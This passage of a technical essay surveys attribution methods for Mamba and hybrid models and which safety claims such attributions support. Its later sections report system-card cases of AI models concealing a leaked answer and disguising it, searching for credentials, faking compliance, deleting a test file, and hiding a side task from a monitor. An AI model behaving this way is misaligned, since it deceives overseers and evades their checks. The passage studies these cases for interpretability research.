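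The unrolled weights credit each token only for the value it wrote. In the example of the two codes, the later sentence matters partly because it removed 41, but the matrix shows that removal only as a missing weight in the earlier sentence's column. The earlier sentence could still matter despite its weight of zero, since deleting the later sentence would make the query return 41.

### How much of the layer the matrix covers

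The core is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before the core, a short convolution blends each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, and the SiLU activation function (also called Swish) transforms the result. The layer then multiplies the core's output by a gate. Ali and colleagues unroll only the core, so their weights refer to positions whose vectors already mix several tokens.

Leaving the convolution out of the attribution matrix can change which token ranks first. Suppose the core at some position reads only from position 3, and the convolution's output at position 3 takes 0.1 from token 1, 0.7 from token 2 and 0.2 from token 3. The core's matrix ranks token 3 first, even though most of what the core read came from token 2.

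Zimerman and colleagues write the other parts as matrices too and multiply them together:

$$H = W'\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ contains the convolution, $Z$ the activation, $\hat\alpha$ the core and $W'$ the gate. For Mamba-2, a later version, the formulation adds a matrix for the extra normalization step. It leaves out biases and the linear maps that process each position separately.

Zimerman and colleagues treat the number by which SiLU multiplies its input as a constant, which reproduces the activation exactly, as DecompX does with a line through the origin. Within one channel, the gate multiplies a whole row by the same number, so it cannot change how tokens in that row rank by absolute weight. But the gate can change the ranking after channels are averaged, because it differs between them.

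In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) treat both the channels and the activation differently. Their method, LaTIM, collects token j's contributions to position i across all channels without averaging them, then applies the gate and the layer's output matrix to get one vector per pair of tokens. An analyst can score this vector by its length, its closeness to the output (the ALTI formula) or its effect on a word's logit (ALTI-Logit).

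Pitorro and Treviso write that SiLU prevents an exact decomposition, because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to the parts. LaTIM applies it to the parts anyway. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to an input of 2, the three treatments give:

| Treatment of SiLU | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total | Layer's actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen multiplier (Zimerman and colleagues) | 2.64 | −0.88 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
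| SiLU of each part (LaTIM) | 2.86 | −0.27 | 2.59 | 1.76 |
| No activation, after retraining (exact LaTIM) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

LaTIM's approximation had a smaller error than the alternatives Pitorro and Treviso describe, which expand SiLU around zero. Freezing the multiplier would have removed the error without retraining, but tokens would then have received no credit for setting the multiplier.

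The retrained version was tested on a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model that translated German into English. Without the SiLU activation, the decomposition error fell to zero and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale). The alignment error rate fell from 0.47 to 0.46, but a model that kept SiLU and had the same extra training also reached 0.46. Removing the approximation error therefore did not measurably improve the token scores on this task. Retraining also changes the model, so the exact decomposition explains a different model from the one the analyst started with.

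### What the resemblance to attention heatmaps shows

Ali et al. and Zimerman et al. both show heatmaps from recurrent models next to ones from transformers and describe them as similar. In both sets, links between distant tokens become more visible in deeper layers.

Both papers process the transformer and recurrent heatmaps differently. For transformers, they show each row after softmax. For recurrent models, they take absolute values and rescale the matrix so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest 1. This removes the signs and overall size of the weights, so a layer with weights near 0.001 can look as active as one with weights near 1. Ali and colleagues caution that some visible columns in the Mamba heatmaps have little activity in practice.

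Some of the resemblance is also automatic. Every decoder's matrix is empty above the diagonal, and decay in a recurrent model gives nearby tokens more weight, which brightens the area next to the diagonal.

The heatmaps are still good evidence of where the larger weights lie within each matrix. They cannot show that the weights mean the same thing in both designs, because the processing removed the differences in sign and total that distinguish Mamba's weights from softmax weights. Plotting signed contributions on a common scale, such as their share of the layer's output, would compare the two designs better.

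### Tests of the larger matrix

Zimerman and colleagues compared their matrix with the core's matrix on Vision Mamba, an image classifier. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area is better when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and a higher area when the least relevant are masked first. The gradient-based score in the table multiplies the implicit weights by the gradients of the predicted class and sets negative results to zero.

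| Score built on the matrix | Most relevant first, core only | Most relevant first, whole layer | Least relevant first, core only | Least relevant first, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Gradient-based | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The larger matrix did better in all six comparisons. Since they use the same model and the same masking, this is strong evidence that the parts outside the core matter for ranking.

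Another test measured how well the maps outlined the main object in an image, which is a test of plausibility but also shows how the parts interact. The full matrix labeled 79.6% of pixels correctly, and leaving out the activation only reduced this to 79.3%. Accuracy fell to 75.1% without the gate and to 70.0% without the convolution, which is below the 72.4% for the core alone. Covering more of a layer does not necessarily improve a ranking if the added parts don't move information between positions.

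The effects on language tasks are smaller. On multiple-choice science questions with Mamba models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the larger matrix raised the score for adding the most relevant words first by about 2% and lowered the error from removing the least relevant words by 10% to 13%. The caption of the results table says that a lower score and a higher error are better, which would make the larger matrix worse on both tests. The caption is probably wrong, because a good ranking should make the output rise quickly when relevant words are added and change little when irrelevant words are removed.

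### Restoring conservation in Mamba

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the gradient multiplied by the input and checks whether the resulting scores sum to the model's output. In Mamba they do not, and the paper traces the failure to three places.

In SiLU, the gradient is the slope of the tangent, and multiplying it by the input does not give the function's value. In the core, a token affects the output both through its input $x_t$ and through the coefficients $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$, so the gradient assigns extra credit that is not part of the output. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the gradient counts their product twice. If the core produces 2 and the gate 3, the product is 6, but the gradient multiplied by the input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12.

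MambaLRP treats SiLU's multiplier and the core's three coefficients as constants, and it gives each of the two factors at the gate half the credit. It also uses special rules for normalization and convolution. The analyst then multiplies the gradient by the input, as in LRP for transformers. Any remaining mismatch between the total credit and the output comes from biases.

Once the coefficients are frozen, credit passes through the core according to exactly the implicit weights that Ali and colleagues derived. Unlike their method, MambaLRP keeps the channels separate and follows the signed credit from a particular prediction through every layer.

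Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it by replacing input features in order of relevance and measuring the model's output for the predicted class. The table gives the area under the curve when the least relevant features are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first, so higher values are better. The text classifiers are versions of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on film reviews and on biographies of medical workers, and the image classifier is Vision Mamba.

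| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Rollout of implicit weights | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Implicit weights with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

Removing the corrections one at a time showed how much each contributed. On film reviews with the 130-million-parameter model, the full method scored 1.98. The score fell to 1.94 without the correction to SiLU, 1.72 without the one at the gate, and 0.58 without the one in the core. On images, removing the correction in the core lowered the score from 4.72 to 0.14.

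This supports freezing the core's coefficients when an analyst wants a useful ranking. But those coefficients determine what Mamba retains. If a word such as "however" makes the model discard what came before it, the frozen method gives the word no credit for that effect. The gradient through the coefficients includes the effect but seems too unstable to use, perhaps because it passes through a long product of decay factors.

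Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to study Mamba's behavior. When a 130-million-parameter Mamba continued passages of up to 8,192 tokens, the ten most relevant tokens were mostly recent, but others were spread throughout the passage. In a needle-in-a-haystack test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked tokens matched the planted passkey, which is good evidence that the method works over long distances.

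A comparison of gender bias is less reliable. Among the five most relevant tokens for the label "nurse", 5.8% were gendered words in the smallest Mamba model, compared with 24% in GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure comes from a study that predates MambaLRP, so different attribution methods may account for part of the gap.

### LaTIM's copying, translation and retrieval tests

Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models to repeat a random string of 50 tokens. A model can only do this by using the original tokens, so a faithful matrix should show a diagonal linking each copied token to its source. They counted this diagonal and the diagonals on either side of it as correct, after seeing that the models' strongest links were often slightly off the main one.

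In the table, AUC is the chance that a correct pair scores higher than an incorrect one, AP is average precision, and "core weights" are those of Ali and colleagues.

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 AP | Mamba-1 recall | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 AP | Mamba-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core weights | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Core weights with gradients | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
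| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | | | |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In Mamba-2, LaTIM did much better than the core weights, and vector length was the best of its three scores on every measure. In Mamba-1, the best score depended on the measure. Vector length had the highest AUC but was the weakest of the three on average precision and recall, where ALTI was best.

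The experiment does not show why LaTIM leads, because LaTIM both includes the convolution and the gate and keeps whole vectors instead of averaging channels. The comparison leaves out the larger matrix of Zimerman and colleagues, which includes the convolution and the gate but does not keep whole vectors. The convolution may explain much of the gap, since a matrix of the core alone misplaces a token by a few positions, and a shift of two positions counts as an error in this test.

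MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is below the 0.5 that random scores would get. Its comparison with the heatmaps in this test is not like-for-like, because the heatmaps come from the layer where copying takes place, while MambaLRP traces a prediction through the whole model.

On translation, the whole-model approach looked better. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned models with 130 and 370 million parameters and measured alignment error rates against German–English links marked by people. For the larger Mamba-1 model, the rate was 0.85 for core weights, 0.44 for LaTIM with vector length, 0.47 for MambaLRP and 0.69 for ALTI-Logit. The figures for core weights and LaTIM come from whichever layer gave the lowest error, an advantage the whole-model methods lacked, so LaTIM's small lead over MambaLRP may come from that choice. Across all the models and language pairs tested, error rates were 0.35 to 0.52 for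 LaTIM with vector length and 0.69 to 0.85 for core weights. The choice of layer doesn't explain that gap, because both methods were scored on their best layer.

The retrieval results are illustrations rather than tests. Mamba-2 found a single planted number in a 1,024-token text at least 99% of the time, but with four numbers under different names, accuracy fell to between 28% and 60%. In one failure, the model returned another name's number. LaTIM's heatmap highlighted both that number and the correct one, which fits the error, while the core weights highlighted phrases such as "number for". According to the paper's text, accuracy falls when the correct name comes first, but the table shows the reverse. With two names, the 370-million-parameter model was right 65% of the time when the correct name came first and 47% when it came second.

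### DeltaTrace on a hybrid model

Many recent language models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of softmax attention layers. Qwen3.5 has one softmax layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 models have 40 layers, of which four use softmax attention and the rest use Mamba-2. Softmax heatmaps therefore cover only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 and a tenth in Granite 4.0.

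DeltaTrace can pass credit through both kinds of layer. In Gated DeltaNet, the keys, values, queries and gates may all differ between the original prompt and the reference prompt. Liang and colleagues divide the change in two ways and average the results. Suppose the share of memory that the layer keeps rises from 0.5 in the reference run to 1 in the original, while a stored number rises from 2 to 6. Their product rises by 5, from 1 to 6.

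| Calculation | Credit to the stored number | Credit to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Original gate, reference memory | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Reference gate, original memory | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

Both calculations are exact, so their average is too. For a real layer, DeltaTrace runs each calculation backward over the whole sequence of memory updates before averaging. A token can therefore receive credit for changing what the memory kept or erased. The unrolled matrix and MambaLRP leave out this credit.

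Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 13 tasks as for Qwen3-8B. Lower RISE and MAS scores are better. The recall budget was 10% of the tokens on the lookup tasks and 30% on the other two tasks with a recall figure. For the questions that combine facts, recall is the share of examples in which the method found every supporting fact.

| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
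|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 53% | 72% | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 |
| Look up 4 keys | 39% | 54% | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.265 | 0.224 |
| Look up 8 keys | 11% | 15% | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 |
| Follow 10 assignments | 82% | 94% | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.204 |
| Combine facts (HotpotQA) | 58% | 96% | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 |
| Mathematics problems | | | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 |

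DeltaTrace had higher recall than FlashTrace on all 11 tasks with marked evidence, lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks and lower MAS on 12. FlashTrace again had better RISE scores when the model had to look up several keys, so DeltaTrace's weakness there is not specific to one architecture. With eight keys, both methods again recovered little more than a random ranking would.

These are the strongest published results here for a current hybrid model, but they do not test the rule for recurrent layers separately. An experiment could freeze the gates in the Gated DeltaNet layers while leaving the softmax rule unchanged and measure how much recall and RISE change.

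### Recurrent layers that build the query

Researchers have usually credited softmax layers with finding exact information in a hybrid model's context, and recurrent layers with summarizing the rest. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers also determine what the softmax layers look for.

Their prompts contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a request for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first became available at a softmax layer in the middle of the model, which they call the reader. From the last position, this layer placed 83% of its attention on the correct pair.

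Zeng and colleagues then took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before the reader, at the last position only, from one prompt into the other. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question, and the reader's attention moved to the matching pair. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers never had this effect.

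They also tested the reader's query and keys separately. The correct pair received the most attention in only about half the prompts when they computed the query without those three layers, but in every prompt when they computed the keys without them. The recurrent layers therefore mainly affect the query rather than the keys.

The recurrent state already contained the information about the question before the last token. Copying only this state from the other prompt, and letting the model process its own last token, also redirected 99% of answers. Copying the last token's input while keeping the original state redirected none.

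A softmax heatmap of the reader would correctly show that the value came from "mango=wood". It might not show any link to the word "mango" in the question, even though that word determined which pair the reader chose. An analyst who treated the heatmap as complete could conclude that the question had no influence. Freezing the reader's attention weights would lead to the same mistake. To find the whole route, an analyst has to follow credit through the softmax query and then back through the recurrent memory. DeltaTrace does this in principle. In one retrieval example from Qwen3.5-9B, its scores highlight both the stored pairs and the names in the question, but one example is weak evidence that it divides the credit correctly.

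The same experiments show why removing a component can be misleading about its role. Removing the three recurrent layers before the reader in Qwen3.5-9B cut the reader's attention on the correct pair from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers found the pair. Accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite 4.0 1B, which are smaller models without such backups.

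Removing the first group of recurrent layers in the 9-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy to 1%, but Zeng and colleagues restored it to 100% by replacing those layers with a linear map that processes each token separately. For this task, the model needed the layers to process individual tokens. It did not need them to carry information from the question to the pairs, or to use the other links between tokens that an implicit attention matrix would show. The replacement did harm general language modeling, raising perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

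The route has more branches in larger models. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer, but copying the outputs of five groups together redirected 98% of answers. Those five groups supplied queries to four different readers, so a heatmap from one reader would cover less of the computation than it would in a smaller model.

The task is artificial, with single-word keys and values in a fixed format, so the experiments do not show how often hybrids build queries this way in ordinary text. However, the mechanism does not seem to depend on one type of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues fitted a linear map between the hidden vectors of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and those of Granite 4.0 1B, which uses Mamba-2. When they used the map to copy the output from Qwen into Granite, Granite answered the question from Qwen's prompt in 98% of cases.

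## Which safety claims an attribution can support

A softmax heatmap from a hybrid model can correctly show which stored pair supplied an answer but omit the word in the question that selected the pair. Such a heatmap supports the claim that the model used the pair, but not the claim that the question had no influence.

| Claim | Safety example | What it requires | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
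| The model used this token | An agent copied a leaked answer | An intervention on the token that changes the output as predicted | A high score |
| The model did not use this token | A hiring model ignored the applicant's gender | Coverage of every path, including attention weights and recurrent memory | A low score in one layer or along one path |
| The token pushed against the answer | A warning made a harmful reply less likely | Signed scores and a stated reference input | Absolute values or vector lengths |
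| Model A relies on it more than model B | A new model defers to users' opinions more than the old one | A common scale, with the same texts and replacements | Shares of each model's own total |
| The scores predict a failure | A detector flags invented statements | Accuracy on new data | A heatmap that looks reasonable |

### Confirming that a model used something

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results, describes how an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and it widened its confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious.

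A high attribution score for the leaked number would be consistent with the model copying it, but the model might also have calculated the same number itself. To find out, an analyst could replace the leaked number with a different one, let the model continue from that point, and check whether the submitted answer changes to match. If the model copied the number, the swap should produce a specific new answer, so it is better evidence than a deletion test. The card reports no such swap, although the model's written reasoning already leaves little doubt about whether it copied the number.

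### Ruling out that it used something

A low score for the word "she" in one attribution matrix does not show that a hiring model ignored the applicant's gender. The word may have changed where later heads attended or what a recurrent layer kept in memory. Its influence may also have reached the decision through other tokens.

*Tracing the Evidence* gives an example of this last problem. A model that processes images and text wrote out its reasoning about a picture of an officer, whose cap was important evidence. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution to the answer. It rose to 51st when the method followed the strongest path through the written reasoning, and to 2nd when it added up all paths through words such as "wearing" and "badge". An analyst who saw only the direct scores would have concluded that the model did not use the cap. Even the sum over all paths could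 miss some influence, because it treats the attention weights as fixed and sets negative contributions to zero.

An analyst can instead change the applicant's gender in many applications and count how often the decision changes. If none of 300 representative applications gets a different decision, the true rate of changes is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). This result limits the influence of the changed words, but not of other clues to gender, such as the name of a women's college. It also shows only that the decisions did not depend on the changed words, since the model may have used them alongside other evidence that was sufficient without them.

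### Claims about direction

Suppose a system prompt contains a warning, and a developer claims that the warning made a harmful reply less likely. The sign of the warning's attribution score depends on what replaces the warning in the comparison.

| Text in the warning's place | Log-probability of the harmful reply | Score of the original warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original warning | −6 | |
| Blank text | −4 | −2 |
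| Stricter warning | −9 | +3 |

The warning made the harmful reply less likely than blank text did, but more likely than a stricter warning did. A claim about the warning's effect is therefore incomplete unless it states what the warning was compared with.

The sign can also depend on the size of the change. Anthropic studied a session in which Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic weakened this feature, the model did not consider searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened it, the model also searched less, because it more often refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehavior more common, while larger increases led mostly to refusals. The sign of a gradient is therefore an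 unreliable guide to the effect of a large change.

### Comparing two models

Row-normalized scores can reverse a comparison between models. For example, a developer might want to know whether a new model defers to users' opinions more than the old one did.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion's share of the prompt's attribution | 40% | 20% |
| Prompt's total effect on the answer's log-probability | 1 | 5 |
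| Opinion's effect on the answer's log-probability | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The opinion has a smaller share in the new model but a larger effect.

*Tracing the Evidence* uses interventions to solve a related problem within one model, where image and text scores have different scales. The method masks the whole image, the whole text, or both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If these falls are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's contribution is

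$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

The image's contribution is the average of the effect of masking it alone and the effect of masking it after the text is masked. If the model's output falls by 4 when the image is masked, by 10 when the text is masked and by 12 when both are masked, the image contributes 3 and the text 9. The method then multiplies all image scores by the same number so that their total is a third of the total for text. The image patches keep their order relative to each other, but a patch can move above or below a word in the ranking.

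Comparing two models also requires a measure that means the same thing in both, such as how often each model reverses its answer when the opinion in the same prompts is changed in the same way. Raw deletion scores are unsuitable because their possible range differs between models.

### Attention as input to a detector

Attention matrices can help detect hallucinations even when they cannot show how a model produced its text. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a small classifier to find hallucinations, which they define as content that the source text contradicts or does not support. They took the attention matrices from Llama-3-8B as it read responses written by six other models, so the matrices cannot show how those models produced the responses.

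For every head, the classifier receives three numbers per token: how much attention the token receives on average, how evenly that attention is spread over later tokens, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. To correct for short rows, Ogasa and Arase multiply each attention weight by the number of tokens in its row:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = i\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\alpha'_{ij}$$

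Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\mu_j$ is the average attention that token j receives.

They compared raw attention weights with norm-based scores on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 responses in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Each of the three tasks had 900 test responses. The table gives token-level F1 in percent. The third detector is a version of Llama-3-8B that they trained to list hallucinated passages. Lookback Lens is an older method that compares attention to the source text with attention to the response.

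| Detector | Question answering | Descriptions of data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Norm-based scores | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, 8-token windows | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The two scores led to different mistakes, and neither was clearly better. In question answering, the detector with raw weights found 68.7% of hallucinated tokens, and 47.7% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. With norm-based scores, it found 54.0%, and 57.4% of its flags were correct. A developer who wanted to miss as few hallucinated tokens as possible might choose raw weights, even though norm-based scores describe a head's output more accurately.

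A detector can also work with a feature whose normalization is hard to justify. The paper's formula for how evenly a token receives attention divides each corrected weight by the total of its row. The factor $i$ then cancels, which removes the correction. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the classifier could still learn how the feature relates to hallucinations.

Accuracy on new data is the harder requirement. The test responses came from the same dataset as the training responses, so the results do not show how well the detector would work on text from newer models. Performance also depended on how common hallucinations were. On the summaries with the smallest share of hallucinated tokens, the fine-tuned model and both versions of the detector had an F1 of zero.

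### Attributing steps of written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues used to score these steps, removes one sentence or step at a time, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability per token of every later step. It then fits a linear equation for each step t:

$$S_t = \sum_s a_{s,t}\,I_s + \sum_{r<t} b_{r,t}\,I_r + c_t$$

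$S_t$ is the average log-probability of step t. $I$ is 1 if a part of the text is present and 0 if it is missing. The index s numbers the parts of the prompt, and r numbers the earlier reasoning steps. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are the attribution scores, and $c_t$ is a constant. When the analyst removes only one part at a time and adds no penalty on large coefficients, each score equals the fall in $S_t$ from removing that part. For a total of 50 prompt sentences and reasoning steps, filling the matrix therefore takes 51 runs, one for each removal and one on the full text.

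The scores measure the effects of interventions, so they can support a claim such as "the model's final calculation depended on step 7". Averaging them per token is another normalization choice. Suppose that removing step 7 lowers the total log-probability of a 40-token step by 4 and that of a 5-token step by 1. The longer step has the larger total drop but the smaller drop per token (0.1 against 0.2). Averaging cannot change how the earlier steps rank by their effect on a single later step, because all of those scores are divided by the same length.

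Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets by perturbing the text in order of its attribution scores. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, AttriCoT did up to 15% to 30% better than Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences and measures the change in all next-token probabilities. It did up to 70% to 165% better than asking a language model for the attributions. AttriCoT's scores come from the same kind of change that the test measures, which may explain part of its lead.

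Redundancy remains a problem, for example when two steps state the same subtotal. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that removes some pairs of steps, but a linear equation can't represent that either step alone is enough. AttriCoT also keeps the later text fixed, so it measures how likely the model was to write that text, not what it would have written instead.

### What written reasoning leaves out

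A table of written steps cannot include a consideration the model never wrote down. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

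If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example, the number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a 10% improvement while the behavior got worse. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. The run that produced these figures was not part of any production model, so they do not measure how often Google's released models hide shortcuts.

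A model can also leave things out of its reasoning when it has instructions to hide them. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a harmful side task without appearing suspicious to a monitor. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4% to 5% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's advantage came from not naming the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic also says that training had inadvertently influenced this model's reasoning, so the result does not show what a model would leave out without such influence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

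Attribution can reveal some shortcuts that a model's written reasoning omits, because the matrix includes the prompt. If a final answer depends on a leaked key in the prompt, replacing the key should change the answer, whatever the model wrote in between. Replacing parts of the prompt would not reveal a shortcut that depends on something the model learned in training.

### Attribution in system cards

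Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses an attribution graph to explain a false statement by the model. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Some features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the false report was deliberate. In the graph, attention to the tool's result supported 492, but a stronger route led back to an answer the model had computed while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on this earlier computation and had not intended to deceive.

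The claim that the model used its earlier answer is plausible. Anthropic could have tested it by suppressing the feature for an answer ending in 91 and checking whether the model then reported 492, but the card mentions no such test. The claim about deception is harder to support because it is a claim of absence. The *Circuit Tracing* method that the card refers to takes attention weights as given. If something related to deception had directed attention away from the tool's result, a graph made this way would not include it.

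The card says little about how Anthropic built this graph. It refers to earlier papers for the method and says the features came from crosscoders, which are trained to represent several layers at once. It does not state how the analysis normalized the edges or handled negative ones, what share of the influence the graph accounts for, or what the pruning threshold was. The figure is a schematic, so readers cannot check these details from it.

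Anthropic reported evidence that complicates the benign explanation. Features for deception and false information became active after the model wrote 491. Another tool, which translates internal vectors into words, produced phrases about a deceptive response at the same point. Anthropic therefore thinks the model recognized the report as misleading after making it.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview relies more on interventions. Anthropic sometimes used gradients to find features that affected the output, but the description of methods does not state whether Anthropic multiplied the gradients by the features' activations or normalized the results. Anthropic then tested selected features and other internal vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream. In experiments on whether the model recognizes tests, it normalized the vectors for all layers by dividing them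 by a single number, which preserved their relative sizes, and subtracted them at a tenth of a typical activation's length. It also steered with unrelated vectors as a control. Suppressing the vectors for test awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior, which is causal evidence that these vectors affect it.

The same card describes a training episode for which this evidence is missing. The model had instructions to avoid macros but used them anyway, and it added an unused variable named to suggest that it had complied. The tool that describes internal vectors produced phrases about fooling a grader, though the model wrote nothing about this. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether these representations affected the model's behavior.

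In another episode, the model deleted a test file. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no sign of the grader among the model's features. It suspects its feature dictionary was too small to include the concept. An attribution graph built from such a dictionary would also omit the concept, so a concept's absence from a graph is weak evidence that the model did not use it.

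### Leads and assurances

Anthropic uses imperfect tools to find behavior that deserves a closer look. While monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it flagged transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, grouped them automatically, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. One transcript found this way showed the model searching for files that described how its task would be graded. Reviewers lose some time on mistaken flags, but a correct flag can reveal a problem that the model's text does not mention.

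Critics worry about unvalidated explanations that nobody checks further. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who trusts a convincing but false account of a prediction. The concern is most serious for reassuring claims, because an attribution that suggests deception usually leads to more tests, whereas one that suggests an innocent explanation may end the investigation. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence from an attribution when using it to stop an investigation than when using it to start one.

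Several imperfect methods together can provide stronger evidence than one, but only if they do not share the same errors. Anthropic used two methods to detect whether Claude Mythos Preview recognized tests. Their results were only weakly correlated, and Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both flagged. Agreement makes a flag more credible but provides little evidence about cases that both methods missed.

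### What a safety report should disclose

A reader can judge an attribution only if the report states the quantity measured, the divisor, the handling of signs, the frozen terms and the reference input. The report should also state whether the ranking stays the same when each of these choices changes. The table applies this list to four of the cases above.

| Item | Hallucination detector | Reasoning steps (AttriCoT) | Image and text scores | Tool-result graph |
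|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Attention weight or norm-based score | Change in log-probability after removal | Projection onto the attention block's output | Effects of features on one another |
| Divisor | Correction for row length, then standardization | Number of tokens in the explained step | Length of the output, then the largest entry in the matrix | Not stated |
| Signs | No negative scores before standardization | Kept | Negatives set to zero | Not stated |
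| Frozen terms | None | Text of later steps | Attention weights | Not stated |
| Reference input | None | Text without the step | Padding tokens, for the image and text totals | Not stated |
| Effect of changing a choice | Compared two quantities | Compared two sets of removals | Compared three sets of paths in one example | Not reported |

Testing every combination of two options for each of the first five items would take 32 runs, but changing one item at a time takes only five besides the original. The divisor needs testing only when the analyst adds up rows, heads or layers. Some changes also alter the question. If a token ranks first against a blank reference and fifth against a stricter warning, both results may be correct, and the analyst should report both. If the question stays the same and the top token changes, the analyst can still make a weaker claim, for example that the token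 was among the top three in all six runs.
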